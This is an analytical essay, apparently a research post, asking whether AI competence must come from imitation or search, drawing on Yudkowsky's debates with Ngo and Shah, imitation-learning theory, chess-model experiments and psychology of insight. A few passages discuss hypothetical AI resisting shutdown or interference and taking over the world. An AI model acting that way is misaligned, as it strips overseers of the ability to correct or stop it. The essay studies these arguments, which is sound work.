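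Another commenter, Toby, imagined writing ten million bits so that no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can do it. Writing ten million bits that play as a nice song scores less and is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because Toby can see the short solution, and that someone guessing at random would find it harder than the song. He is right about the guesser, but this means the score measures how small the target is and is a poor guide to how hard it is to hit.

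The score also depends on which outcomes one counts as possible. *How to measure optimisation power* asks what would count as a million random tries. Opening the lock scores 66 bits if the possible outcomes are the codes, but only 1 bit if they are "open" and "shut". Demski had noticed the same thing about controllers, where whoever is judging the controller has to supply the space of possibilities.

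Yudkowsky did limit the idea. If a coin always lands heads, we can just say so, without saying that it wants to. Talk of optimization becomes useful when people can disturb a system and still predict where it will end up, but can't predict the steps in between. On this definition, the broadest in the debate, search is whatever brings varied starting points to one result. I will call it the outcome definition. Yudkowsky acknowledged that it depends partly on the observer, since a powerful enough mind could predict a human's every step and wouldn't need to talk about what the human wants.

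A reader of the first Ngo–Yudkowsky log proposed distinguishing outcome pumps from consequentialists. An outcome pump is anything that, judged from outside, effectively brings about an outcome. A consequentialist selects actions by the consequences it expects, or has a history in which that selection took place. Any competent consequentialist is an outcome pump. The reader took Yudkowsky and his colleagues to be claiming the reverse as well, that only consequentialists can be outcome pumps, and offered fires and black holes as possible counterexamples. A fire, for instance, can start almost anywhere in a dry forest and leave the same ash. The reader admitted that these examples weren't very informative, because nobody can redirect a black hole to a different result.

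Yudkowsky replied that we should forget about consequentialists for now and talk only about powerful outcome pumps, because one should understand the work before the engines that do it. That is reasonable advice for thinking about danger, but it doesn't answer the reader's question. The two-way claim needs an answer because it is about how outcome pumps come to exist.

### The charge of equivocation

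These definitions get the two-way claim into trouble. In the narrow sense, it has obvious counterexamples. The algebra student solves an equation that nobody has solved before, the missile flies a new path, and the cat catches a mouse that has never run that way. None of them compares candidates, and none of them copied the solution. (Whether any such case amounts to a third source of competence is a separate matter, since the student did copy a method.)

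In the broad sense of "search", the claim that all competence is copied or found by search can hardly be false. Every animal came from evolution and every trained network came from a process that kept improvements, so whatever they can do came from search. This includes imitation learning, which relies on gradient descent, so even copied competence is found by search.

Under the outcome definition, search means getting the same result from varied starting points. Competence means the same thing in this debate, so the claim that competence without a demonstrator comes from search is true by definition.

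People can obscure the difference between the broad and narrow senses of "search" by switching from one to the other partway through an argument. They might begin with the cat, whose skill has to come from somewhere and evidently came from past successes and failures. They might then conclude that an AI able to solve new problems will contain something that compares plans by their outcomes, and that may prefer plans its makers would hate. The beginning uses the broad sense and the conclusion uses the narrow one. A bottle cap also owes its shape to past successes and failures, because people kept the designs that didn't leak, but it doesn't compare plans. Unless something else connects the two senses, the first half of the argument doesn't establish the second, even if both are true.

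Yudkowsky would probably say that critics focus too much on his wording. He told Ngo that he kept changing his description because people fixated on whichever formal version he had given them, invented a slightly different form of consequentialist thinking and declared it exempt. But people can't check whether he is right unless they can tell what would count as a real exception.

Ngo made a complaint of this kind in a public discussion that Shah and Yudkowsky quote at length. When Yudkowsky called something a prediction of his theory of consequentialism, Ngo said he felt much as he would if George Soros called it a prediction of reflexivity, Soros's theory that beliefs about markets change the markets. He objected that, outside very special cases, Yudkowsky's idea wasn't defined well enough to predict anything reliably, not that it fitted AI badly. Since Yudkowsky found the full idea so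 hard to explain, Ngo asked for impressive predictions made in advance, to help tell whether it was a precise concept or an evocative metaphor.

Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. Probability theory is a different kind of idea from an empirical theory like Newtonian gravity, which led astronomers to Neptune, so he didn't think we should expect it to make that kind of discovery. He suggested asking how we know that a particular thing in the world is close to the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense. Calculus does, he said, because its application to mechanics is so precisely defined. He thought evolutionary theory lies about halfway between the two, and that people easily get confused when they apply it to culture.

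I think Ngo is right about the order of these questions. It's hard to say whether a language model is close to search without knowing what would be far from it. The visual cortex was the clearest example of something that doesn't search, and even it counts only if we leave out evolution.

### What a broad concept can do

A broad definition can still be useful. In physics, a heat engine is anything that takes in heat from something hot, gives off some of it to something colder, and does work with the difference. That covers steam locomotives, car engines and machines that nobody has invented yet. Building on the French engineer Sadi Carnot's 1824 work, physicists proved that no heat engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − T_c/T_h of its heat into work, where T_h and T_c are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides, measured from absolute zero. With the hot side at 500 kelvin and the cold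 side at 300, the limit is 40%, whatever the engine's design.

Yudkowsky made this comparison himself, likening people who hope for a powerful planner without consequentialism to an inventor who says that the laws of thermodynamics don't apply to a new engine because it isn't the one in the textbook. The best form of his reply to the charge of equivocation is that "search" can cover any number of mechanisms, provided that something follows about all of them that wasn't already in the definition, just as the 40% limit isn't part of what "heat engine" means.

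The earlier point that information about the answer has to come from somewhere is true of everything that searches, but it doesn't distinguish search from other methods. It applies as much to a thief who copies the owner or calculates the code as to one who listens for clicks.

The other candidate, which worries Yudkowsky, is that whatever produces the outputs that lead to the most paperclips will produce outputs that stop people from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. This is a consequence of the definition, not part of it, and it applies to a time machine as much as to a mind. If it held for every strong search, the broad concept would support a general conclusion about very different systems, as "heat engine" does in physics.

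But it doesn't follow from strength alone. A calculator that multiplies two twenty-digit numbers picks the right answer out of roughly 10⁴⁰ possibilities, which is about 133 bits, twice as many as the lock. Yet it does nothing to stop anyone from switching it off. Yudkowsky could reply that a calculator aims at a number, not a state of the world, and I think that reply is right. But then the conclusion depends on the kind of target as well as its size, and the definition has to specify the kind. It's also unclear how much of what is true of the best possible outputs is true of very good ones.

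The same reader who asked about fires and black holes suspected that, in physics, people understood engines before they understood work. The history partly supports this. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for about a century when Carnot published, and he was trying to understand how to make them more efficient.

### Insight and the mutilated checkerboard

Psychologists had a similar dispute about whether insight is a form of search. The Gestalt psychologists, whose school began in Germany in the 1910s, held that people solve some problems by suddenly seeing them differently, not by trying one thing after another. Max Wertheimer's best-known example was finding the area of a parallelogram. A child who can find the area of a rectangle may notice that the triangle sticking out at one end of the parallelogram would exactly fill the gap at the other.

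*In Search of Insight*, by Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon (1990), argues that this is search after all, but among ways of representing the problem. Kaplan and Simon studied a puzzle that uses a checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, leaving 62 squares. The solver must cover the board with 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, or prove that it can't be done.

Most people start by placing dominoes, but Kaplan and Simon estimate that an exhaustive search would take 758,148 placements. One graduate student in chemical engineering worked for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without finding the short proof that the dominoes can't cover the board. The removed corners are opposite and so have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each.

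Kaplan and Simon reasoned that people fail because little in the puzzle suggests thinking about pairs of colours, and that anything that narrows the search for a representation should help. They gave people different versions of the board, with squares that were blank, coloured as usual, labelled "black" and "pink", or labelled with the familiar pair "bread" and "butter". People did best with the bread-and-butter board and worst with the blank one. It also helped to notice what stayed the same across failed attempts, such as the two leftover squares always having the same colour.

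The redescription did predict something, but a Gestalt psychologist could have predicted much the same, since a board that draws attention to pairs should make it easier to see the problem in terms of pairs. The result supports Kaplan and Simon's list of what helps people find a new representation more than it supports calling the process a search.

Other evidence that seems to favour the Gestalt side is just as inconclusive. In *Intuition in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe (1987) asked people to rate every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution. On algebra problems the ratings climbed gradually, but on insight problems they stayed fairly flat until just before people found the answer. A sudden change of view could explain this pattern, but so could search without feedback. A thief trying codes on a lock without clicks would give similar ratings,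 because every failed code feels the same until the lock opens.

No result could refute the bare claim that insight is search. If someone had solved the checkerboard puzzle at once, Kaplan and Simon could have said that the search was short. They made their account testable by specifying what the solver was searching through and what would narrow the search. The claim that an AI found a new solution by search needs the same details to be testable.

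## How far can copying go beyond what was copied?

Imitation learning doesn't reward a model for doing better than its demonstrators. If the chess players it learns from make a bad move, training makes the model more likely to play that move too, and a better move would count as an error. So it's natural to expect copiers to do no better than their demonstrators, and even to fall somewhat short of them, because no copy is perfect and small imperfections can add up over many steps.

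### How a copier's mistakes add up

Suppose a model learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver. The recordings mostly show the middle of the lane, because careful drivers stay there. Sooner or later the model steers slightly wrong and the car drifts towards the verge, where the model has few examples to copy. It is then more likely to steer wrong again, which takes the car even further from the situations in the recordings.

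Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a copier makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations its demonstrator gets into, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over T steps, the copier's total loss can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε. This bound grows with the square of T because a longer task gives more chances for a first mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to affect.

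With a 1% chance of error at each step, a copier has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If it always recovers immediately, it gets one step in 100 wrong on average. If its first mistake makes every later step wrong too, it gets about 37 wrong on average. Over ten steps, a copier that never recovers would get only about half a step wrong on average, so making the task ten times longer multiplies the number of wrong steps by about 70.

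One remedy is to let the copier act, ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it got into, add the answers to the training data and train again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves that the copier's shortfall against the expert then grows only in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from the copier's mistakes within a few steps. The paper tests the method on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. But the method requires an expert who can answer questions, and there may not be one for a new problem.

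Later theory was more favourable to plain copying. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed copiers that learn with the penalty −log p, which is also used for language models, rather than by counting right and wrong actions. For a given number of demonstrations by an expert who never acts at random, the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of steps, not its square. If the total reward for the task also stays within a fixed range however long it takes, the shortfall needn't grow at all. Foster and colleagues saw this when they trained copiers to control a simulated walker and to play an Atari game. The improved result requires the copier to use the same weights at every step, and the shortfall can still grow with the square of the number of steps when the expert acts partly at random.

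It also requires that some setting of the copier's weights would reproduce the expert exactly. When none does, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) suggests that no efficient method can stop errors from growing with length, at least in the worst case. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that copiers do worse on longer tasks more because of this mismatch between copier and expert than because they have too few demonstrations. It seems unlikely that any language model could exactly reproduce everyone who has written a web page, so the mismatch probably affects language models, the copiers people care about most.

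Copying errors can grow faster in robots than in language models. A robot's movements vary continuously, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a simple copier's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the expert is smooth and the surroundings are stable. With discrete tokens, the growth is at most polynomial. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) describes a worst case in which the error doubles with every step, growing about a millionfold in twenty steps. Predicting the expert's actions from earlier situations, as a robot does when it commits to several movements at a time, provably reduces this growth.

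These results are all about how much worse a copier can do than its demonstrator. Ross and Bagnell's bound limits how much worse the copier can do but not how much better, so it allows some of the copier's departures from the demonstrator to be improvements.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose five chess players each find the best move 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three of them find it is

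0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 68%

so the group would play better by majority vote than any of its members does alone. With 101 such players, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The independence matters a great deal. If all five learned the same faulty opening from the same book, the vote just repeats the fault.

A model that imitates many players can produce the result of such a vote without anyone having to count the votes. It learns to give each move in a position roughly the probability with which the players chose it. If it picks moves with those probabilities, it plays like a randomly chosen player and blunders as often. But lowering the model's temperature makes it favour its most likely moves more strongly. Near zero, it always plays the most likely move, so if 60% of the players get a position right, the model gets it right every time.

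*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses its title term for cases where a copier scores higher than its best demonstrator. In a mathematical setting where every demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied each example, the paper proves that this can't happen at ordinary sampling temperature, because the copier's score is then an average of the demonstrators' scores. It can happen at low temperature, even with a single demonstrator who plays perfectly apart from occasional random slips, because the slips are scattered over many moves while the good play is concentrated on a few.

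Zhang and colleagues tested this on about a billion games from the chess site Lichess. Each model learned only from players rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw each game as text, with no picture of the board, no rules and no reward for winning. To rate the models, they had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, at three of its weaker settings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 scores about 95% against one rated 1000, so the model limited to 1000 made a large improvement for a pure copier.

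Most of the gain came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. This is what one would expect if weak players mostly play sensibly and lose through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 didn't get past 1500. Zhang and colleagues found that its training games contained less variety of moves in the same position. They suggested that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player isn't like a 2000-rated player with noise. Stronger players presumably share their remaining mistakes, because they miss what a better player would see. Voting doesn't correct shared mistakes, because a move that hardly anyone plays will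 lose the vote even if it is the best one.

I would classify this as copying, because no part of the procedure checks which moves win games, and the model plays the most popular move rather than the most successful. (Gradient descent trained the model, but it trains nearly every model, so we can't use it to tell these cases apart.) The search, in the broad sense, happened earlier, when thousands of amateurs found out which moves lost them games. The copiers in Rendell's tournament improved because a few of their copying errors were useful and spread, whereas this model improves by discarding errors, without any check on whether some were useful. Zhang and colleagues say their result is no evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

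### Knowing whom to copy

Most people are wrong about most specialised subjects, and often in the same way, so a majority vote on tax law would give wrong answers. A copier can still do well if it follows tax lawyers on tax and plumbers on plumbing. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. They distinguish it from skill denoising, which is the averaging just described, and from skill generalization, which is combining what different experts know.

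The model doesn't need labels showing who is an expert. It's enough that people write more about what they know. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that a copier can outperform both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where r_a(x) is how well a does on question x, g(a|x) is the probability that an answer to x in the training data came from a, and E is the average over test questions. In words, whoever is better on a question has to be the one who tends to answer it. If confident amateurs write most of what there is to read about medicine, the condition can fail.

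To test each kind of transcendence separately, they invented facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. They then trained a model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. For a typical fact, the 20 or so experts who knew it gave the same answer while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the correct answer was usually the most common even though most experts were wrong.

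For skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert their own specialities. Some experts knew only 1% of all the facts. The model came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own areas.

That is much better than any single expert did, but some expert had already given every correct answer. Skill selection is therefore literally copying. It can combine the skills of a thousand specialists in one generalist, which no person could become in a lifetime, but it doesn't solve any problem that all the specialists failed to solve.

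### Combining what nobody knew together

Suppose one expert knows who composed a song and another knows where that composer was born. Neither can say where the song's composer was born, and the answer doesn't appear in the training data. A model that has learned both facts might be able to give it. This is a small new problem, because no demonstrator has the answer.

Abreu and colleagues gave their model 80,000 examples of such two-step questions, all of which a single expert could answer, and then asked it questions that needed two experts. It answered 34% correctly, compared with the 20% it would have scored by guessing from which names and relations often occur together. The model knew the separate facts almost perfectly, so its errors came mostly from failing to combine them. When it could write out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that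 this turns the problem back into skill selection, because once the composer's name is written down, each remaining step needs only one expert.

Fu and Liu (2026) found similar results in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*. They used four standard sets of problems in which every part and rule in the test has appeared in training, but never in the same combination. For instance, a model that has seen "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" has to carry out "jump twice and turn left". After imitation learning, a version of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored from 12% to 91%, depending on the test, with the lowest score on a test of unfamiliar lengths. When the models got a new combination wrong, they often produced a familiar one instead.

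Adding reinforcement learning raised the 12% to at most 23% and the 91% to at most 92%. When Fu and Liu let the models make many attempts at each problem, those with and without reinforcement learning did about equally well. So the imitators could often produce the right combination, but it wasn't their most likely answer.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* that if demonstrations always show a skill alongside the same other skills, a copier can reproduce them perfectly without learning where one skill ends and the next begins. A cook who has only seen people chop onions just before frying them might not think of chopping them for a salad. In their account, imitation provides the parts, and reinforcement learning separates them by rewarding variations that work, but it can only reward variations the model already produces occasionally. *Compositional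 Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes three further difficulties: chains longer than those in training, switches from one skill to another, and steps that depend on much earlier ones.

Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026), in *Beyond Mimicry*, go further and say that the ability to combine learned parts is "conspicuously absent" from modern imitation learning. That claim is too strong for language models, and probably for robots as well. *RoboCoach* (2026) reports tests of robots on four combinations of their skills that were left out of training. The robots succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts at setting a table and making tea, but in only 3 of 20 at pressing a button and pulling a lamp cord. Their average success rate was 35%, compared with 0% for a single model used as a baseline.

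Combination is the hardest of these cases to classify. The model copied the parts but not the answer, which nobody had given. It also didn't compare several answers and keep the best one, at least when it answered in a single step. Gradient descent did find a general way of joining facts, because joining them lowered the penalty on the 80,000 examples, but that was a search for a method, not for this answer. The school method of multiplication is similar in this respect. If the two-way claim has an exception, it is more likely to be combination than averaging or selection.

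### Stockfish's search in another player

Chess also provides the clearest example of copying from a demonstrator that searches. Stockfish examines very many possible continuations before it moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this skill a network could learn without examining continuations itself. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, estimating the chance of winning after each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained networks to predict the estimates.

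The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Memory can't explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. The network also fully solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Only about 1% of those puzzles began from a position in the training data.

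The network did less well against other programs. In a tournament it was rated 2299, while Stockfish, with the same 50 milliseconds per move, was rated 2711. By the usual formula, a player that far behind scores about 9% of the possible points against the stronger player. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people may resign lost positions that programs would play on, that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and that ratings against people and programs may not be comparable.

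By the narrow definition, this player does search a little, although people often describe it as searchless. It uses the network to score every legal move, typically about 30, and plays the one with the highest score. This search is only one move deep, and most of its quality comes from the scores. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that predicts which move Stockfish would choose, without comparing moves. In a comparison of small networks, that version solved 66% of the puzzles, compared with 83% for the version that scores moves. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of training data, since Stockfish provided an estimate for every legal move but only one best move per position.

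The lack of a deeper search did sometimes hurt the network's play. In overwhelmingly winning positions, many moves got the same top score, so it could switch between different ways of winning and never finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by having Stockfish choose among the five best moves when both the network and Stockfish rated all five at least 99% likely to win.

Almost all of the skill came from Stockfish's search during those 24 years of processor time. The version that predicts moves is copying by the strictest definition, and the stronger version copied Stockfish's judgement of moves rather than its behaviour. Stockfish's own way of evaluating positions came from a network that had learned from an earlier Stockfish, which used rules of thumb devised by people. Campbell would have recognised this as stored trial and error. The finished player compares 30 moves and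 picks one, so examining it alone would reveal very little of the search that made it good.

Ruoss and colleagues also note that the method needs a strong oracle and is unlikely to produce a player much better than that oracle. Averaging might in principle have made the player stronger than Stockfish, which makes some mistakes in 50 milliseconds, but in practice the player lost far more strength from imperfect copying than it may have gained from averaging.

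A network can also learn from searches that it took part in. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that plays at grandmaster level, choosing each move in one pass without looking ahead. Its skill came from self-play, in which Leela's programs play against themselves and use tree search to choose their moves, with no stronger player to copy. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, adding tree search to an earlier Leela network raised its rating from at most 2418 to 2858. A search that improves on the network's play gives the network something better to learn from, and the improved network makes the next search better. This training is search in the broad sense, even though the resulting player can choose its moves without searching, like the one trained on Stockfish.

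### Tasks nobody can demonstrate

Some tasks are too hard for the people who are supposed to demonstrate them. In Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, unaided operators controlling a robot remotely succeeded in at most one of ten attempts at each of these tasks: carrying a plate of eight small tomatoes to a higher surface without spilling any, standing a marker upright on a table, and pouring wine into a glass held by a robot hand.

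Song and colleagues had an AI coding agent write a program that sits between the operator and the robot and corrects risky commands, such as tilting the plate too far. After each round of attempts, the agent studied recordings of what went wrong and revised the program. In one round, the operator got the marker upright in nine out of ten attempts but knocked it over when letting go. The next version held the hand still while the fingers opened, then allowed it to move only straight up. With the best version of the program for each task, operators succeeded in 70–90% of their attempts. A model trained to imitate these corrected movements succeeded in 60–70% of its attempts, with the same program still checking its commands.

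Part of this is copying, because the model learned from movements that a person had guided. But no unaided operator had the competence to put down a marker without toppling it. That competence came from trying things, looking at the failures and keeping the program that worked best, which is search in the broad sense. Song and colleagues got beyond their demonstrators by using search to improve the demonstrations before the model learned from them.

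### "A bit beyond" the best humans

In *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, tailcalled predicted that imitation would get "a bit beyond" human level but produce nothing truly novel. tailcalled expected the gain to come from skill selection, and the prediction is about right for selection. It would make a model roughly as good as the best people in any one field, and unusual only in being that good in every field.

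It's less accurate about averaging. Going from a rating of 1000 to about 1500, or from 20% of the facts to more than 80%, is more than a bit. But these gains were large because the demonstrators were poor and their mistakes were scattered. The model limited to 1500 did no better than its demonstrators, and ordinary club players exceed that level. If the best people in a field make the same remaining mistakes, averaging will do little for a model that already matches them, which is the case tailcalled was writing about.

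An answer can be new without being superhuman, though tailcalled's example of a truly novel capability is a far-superhuman one. The birthplace of the song's composer is new in the sense that nobody had worked it out, although anyone with both facts could have done so. Many more answers like this remain to be found. A hundred skills can be combined into 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and in any field with that many skills, no one has tried most of these combinations. Some will be useless, but others may be discoveries. So "nothing truly novel" is wrong if it means that a copier can't solve a problem that none of its demonstrators had solved.

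The claim is easier to defend for difficult problems. The combinations in these tests were short, and copiers still got many of them wrong. A hard new problem may need dozens of unfamiliar steps in a row, and mistakes then add up as they do for the driver who drifts off the road. If a copier gets each new combination right 90% of the time, it has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right and about a 0.5% chance of getting fifty. More skilful copying would raise those chances, but so would noticing a wrong step and trying another, which is search.

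None of these mechanisms provides a skill that isn't a cleaned-up, well-chosen or recombined version of skills in the data. Abreu and colleagues call finding such a skill "skill discovery" and mention that their framework leaves it out. Yudkowsky's strawberry problem, which he thought would take something like a new engineering discipline, may need several such skills. No experiment described here shows a copier acquiring one by imitation alone.

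## Does copying a problem solver mean copying the search?

An apprentice can copy a baker's method for handling an unfamiliar flour as well as the baker's bread. The baker makes five small loaves with different amounts of water, cuts them open and keeps the recipe for the best one. An apprentice who copies this method can find recipes for flours the baker has never seen. The apprentice finds each of those recipes by search but copied the habit of searching from the baker, so it is unclear whether to call the skill copied.

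The chess network that learned from Stockfish resembles the first apprentice. It copied the results of Stockfish's search and plays well without looking more than one move ahead. People solve problems partly by trying things and rejecting most of them, and they write some of this down in the text that language models learn from. If a model can learn this process from their writing, it could solve problems that none of its demonstrators had solved, even if it was trained only to imitate. The two-way claim would still hold, since the new solutions would come from search, but it would not support the argument that imitators never find anything new.

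### From multiplication to science

On 13 November 2021, in the final log of the MIRI series, Shah proposed training AI through debate. Two copies of a language model answer the same question and argue about it, a human judge picks the better answer, and training rewards the winner. The questions would start with topics such as mathematical theorems, move on to ones like the minimum wage, and end with what to do next to save the world. Yudkowsky doubted that a model trained on text would get that far. Shah asked him to suppose that one had, and to say what would go wrong next.

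In the log of Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky replied that if such a model has learned to predict what people write about multiplication, something inside it must multiply. Some arithmetic supports him. A model could memorise the products of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, which is too many to memorise, so a model that reliably predicts their products has to calculate them.

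Yudkowsky thought the same held for science. Before people write about a scientific problem, they consider rival hypotheses, notice where each one fails and revise it until the errors go away. Someone studying orbits before calculus exists may have to invent it. A model that predicts what this person will write has to do the same work in some way. Yudkowsky asked whether the model would contain "a little goal-oriented mind" that solves science problems as people do, reasoning backward from what it wants to explain and forward from its hypotheses, or something else that does the same work without goals. He had little confidence that anyone had thought of such an alternative.

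Shah had already said that he expected the model to represent a world that texts make true or false claims about, and to have ways of deriving new claims from accepted ones, including claims about which actions achieve a goal. He now used an example to check that he had understood Yudkowsky's question. Someone who wants a theory of neural networks might reason backward by looking for hypotheses that would explain a puzzling result, and forward by taking measurements that might be informative. If Yudkowsky meant this kind of reasoning, Shah said, then yes, the model would be doing something similar.

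The two of them spent some time sorting out what "prediction" meant. Training scores the model on predicting words, while a scientist tries to predict orbits or chemical reactions. Yudkowsky meant both. He was describing a process that predicts the world, which training produced because it helps the model predict words. The model was trained only on what scientists wrote, not on this process itself, and gradient descent built whatever improved its predictions of their next words.

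The comparison with multiplication supports the idea that something in the model solves the problem, but not that it does so by searching. The school method of multiplication involves no search, and a network might multiply by some method that no person uses. Yudkowsky also needs the premise that science has no search-free method like the one for multiplication to get from "does science" to "reasons towards goals". This is the dispute about the rulebook again, and the premise was never tested in the conversation because Shah granted the conclusion.

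The argument also depends on how well the model predicts. Suppose a scientific paper has 5,000 tokens and a decent model's penalty averages 2 bits per token, or 10,000 bits in total. If the main finding could equally well have gone either way, a model that can't work it out incurs a 1-bit penalty for guessing. The finding is then in the model's context, so it doesn't have to guess again later in the paper. So a model able to do the science would reduce its penalty on the paper by 0.01%. Training does reward that improvement, but it rewards better prediction of grammar and citation habits much more. A model could therefore become very good at predicting scientific text before it contained anything that does science.

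Shah disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether the model's internal goals would be bad. He asked why human scientists don't take over the world in order to do better science. Yudkowsky gave several answers that he himself called dumb, including that most people aren't clever enough to have the option, and that Francis Bacon, who invented the concept of science, did want to take over the world with it. Shah found the larger argument circular because it showed that a capable system with a bad goal would make dangerous plans, but not why the goal would be bad. He also didn't think that learning by prediction was enough to make a model safe. Both men agreed that training a model to predict text could, in principle, produce one that searches, which is the point that matters for the two-way claim.

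### Predicting someone and being someone

Yudkowsky (2023) later argued, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting people can take more ability than they have themselves. He imagined a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the two primes. Whoever wrote the line "8051, 83, 97" only had to multiply. To predict what follows 8051, a model must find its factors, which is much harder than multiplying when the primes are large. Yudkowsky didn't expect language models to manage this with large primes, but he used the example to show that the training task keeps getting harder beyond the level of the people who wrote the text.

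He gave other examples of text that is harder to predict than to write. The results section of a paper reports what happened in an experiment, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. A person can spend an hour writing a rap battle that the model has to predict as it goes along. Somebody asked to make up words might say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo" without any effort, but a mind that gave "mongo" a 20% chance after hearing the first three words would have to know the speaker extraordinarily well. If that mind then imitated the speaker, including the speaker's mistakes, it wouldn't necessarily be as error-prone as the speaker.

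The prime number example is hard to reconcile with the claim that competence comes only from copying or search. A model that learned to factor from such a list wouldn't have copied factoring from the writers, who never factored anything, yet its training would be imitation learning. The writers knew the primes before writing down their product, whereas the model sees only the product. Similarly, a scientist writing up an experiment has already seen the data. Whenever writers know something that isn't yet on the page, a model that imitates them perfectly has to work it out, and no demonstrator shows it how. Any competence it gains this way comes from gradient descent, which is search in the broad sense.

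Several readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thought its title went beyond its argument. One pointed out that the title describes what the models are, while the examples only describe the task they train on. Readers also objected to Yudkowsky's statement that this task is harder than "being an actual human". One wrote that being human doesn't top out at human ability either, since cleverer people are better at it. A defender replied that the post needed only the modest claim that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. Yudkowsky agreed with a similar reading.

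On that reading, the post is right about what training rewards, but it doesn't describe what any model has learned. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, warns against confusing these levels. It argues that people are predictors too, at the level where the description fits AI, because they predict what they will sense next. Calling a model a predictor reveals as little about how it thinks as calling people predictors reveals about how they think.

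Another reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* defended the rival word "simulator" for a model that people use to generate text by repeatedly drawing a token from its predictions and adding it to the text. If a model could perfectly predict a weak chess player's blunders, it would play those blunders when someone used it to generate that player's moves. The user wouldn't see in the game any extra competence the model needed to make the predictions.

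### Is text too thin to learn thinking from?

Yudkowsky also held that text is a poor source for learning to think, which seems to conflict with the idea that predicting text demands thinking. In the exchange with Shah, he described small steps towards the deep patterns behind investigation and engineering, such as mammals learning to reason about space, early hominids chipping flint handaxes, and people playing with Lego. People then express the patterns in writing, and readers can pick them up. He saw no comparable series of steps that would lead gradient descent to those patterns from text alone, though he said a network the size of a galaxy "might find something".

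Shah thought it would take far less than a galaxy, and suggested training a model to imitate a person who is reasoning well. He did accept that a system that also learned from acting would probably get there first. (Later models reason much better than Yudkowsky expected of text-trained ones, but they had reinforcement learning as well.)

In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky wrote that words only trace people's real thoughts, and that nobody can put the thinking underneath into a dataset. He concluded that training a powerful system entirely by imitating human words would be hard, and probably impossible. He allowed one exception, a system powerful enough to contain intelligences that figure out the humans, but said it would no longer really be imitating human thought.

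With that exception, the two ideas fit together. One is about what a very good predictor needs, and the other is about how much help it gets. A pupil who has a list of multiplication problems with answers but no working is in the same position as the model. To predict the next answer reliably, the pupil has to be able to multiply, but the page doesn't show how. Together, the two ideas imply that an imitator of text will either stay shallow or develop its own thinking, which need not resemble that of the people who wrote the text.

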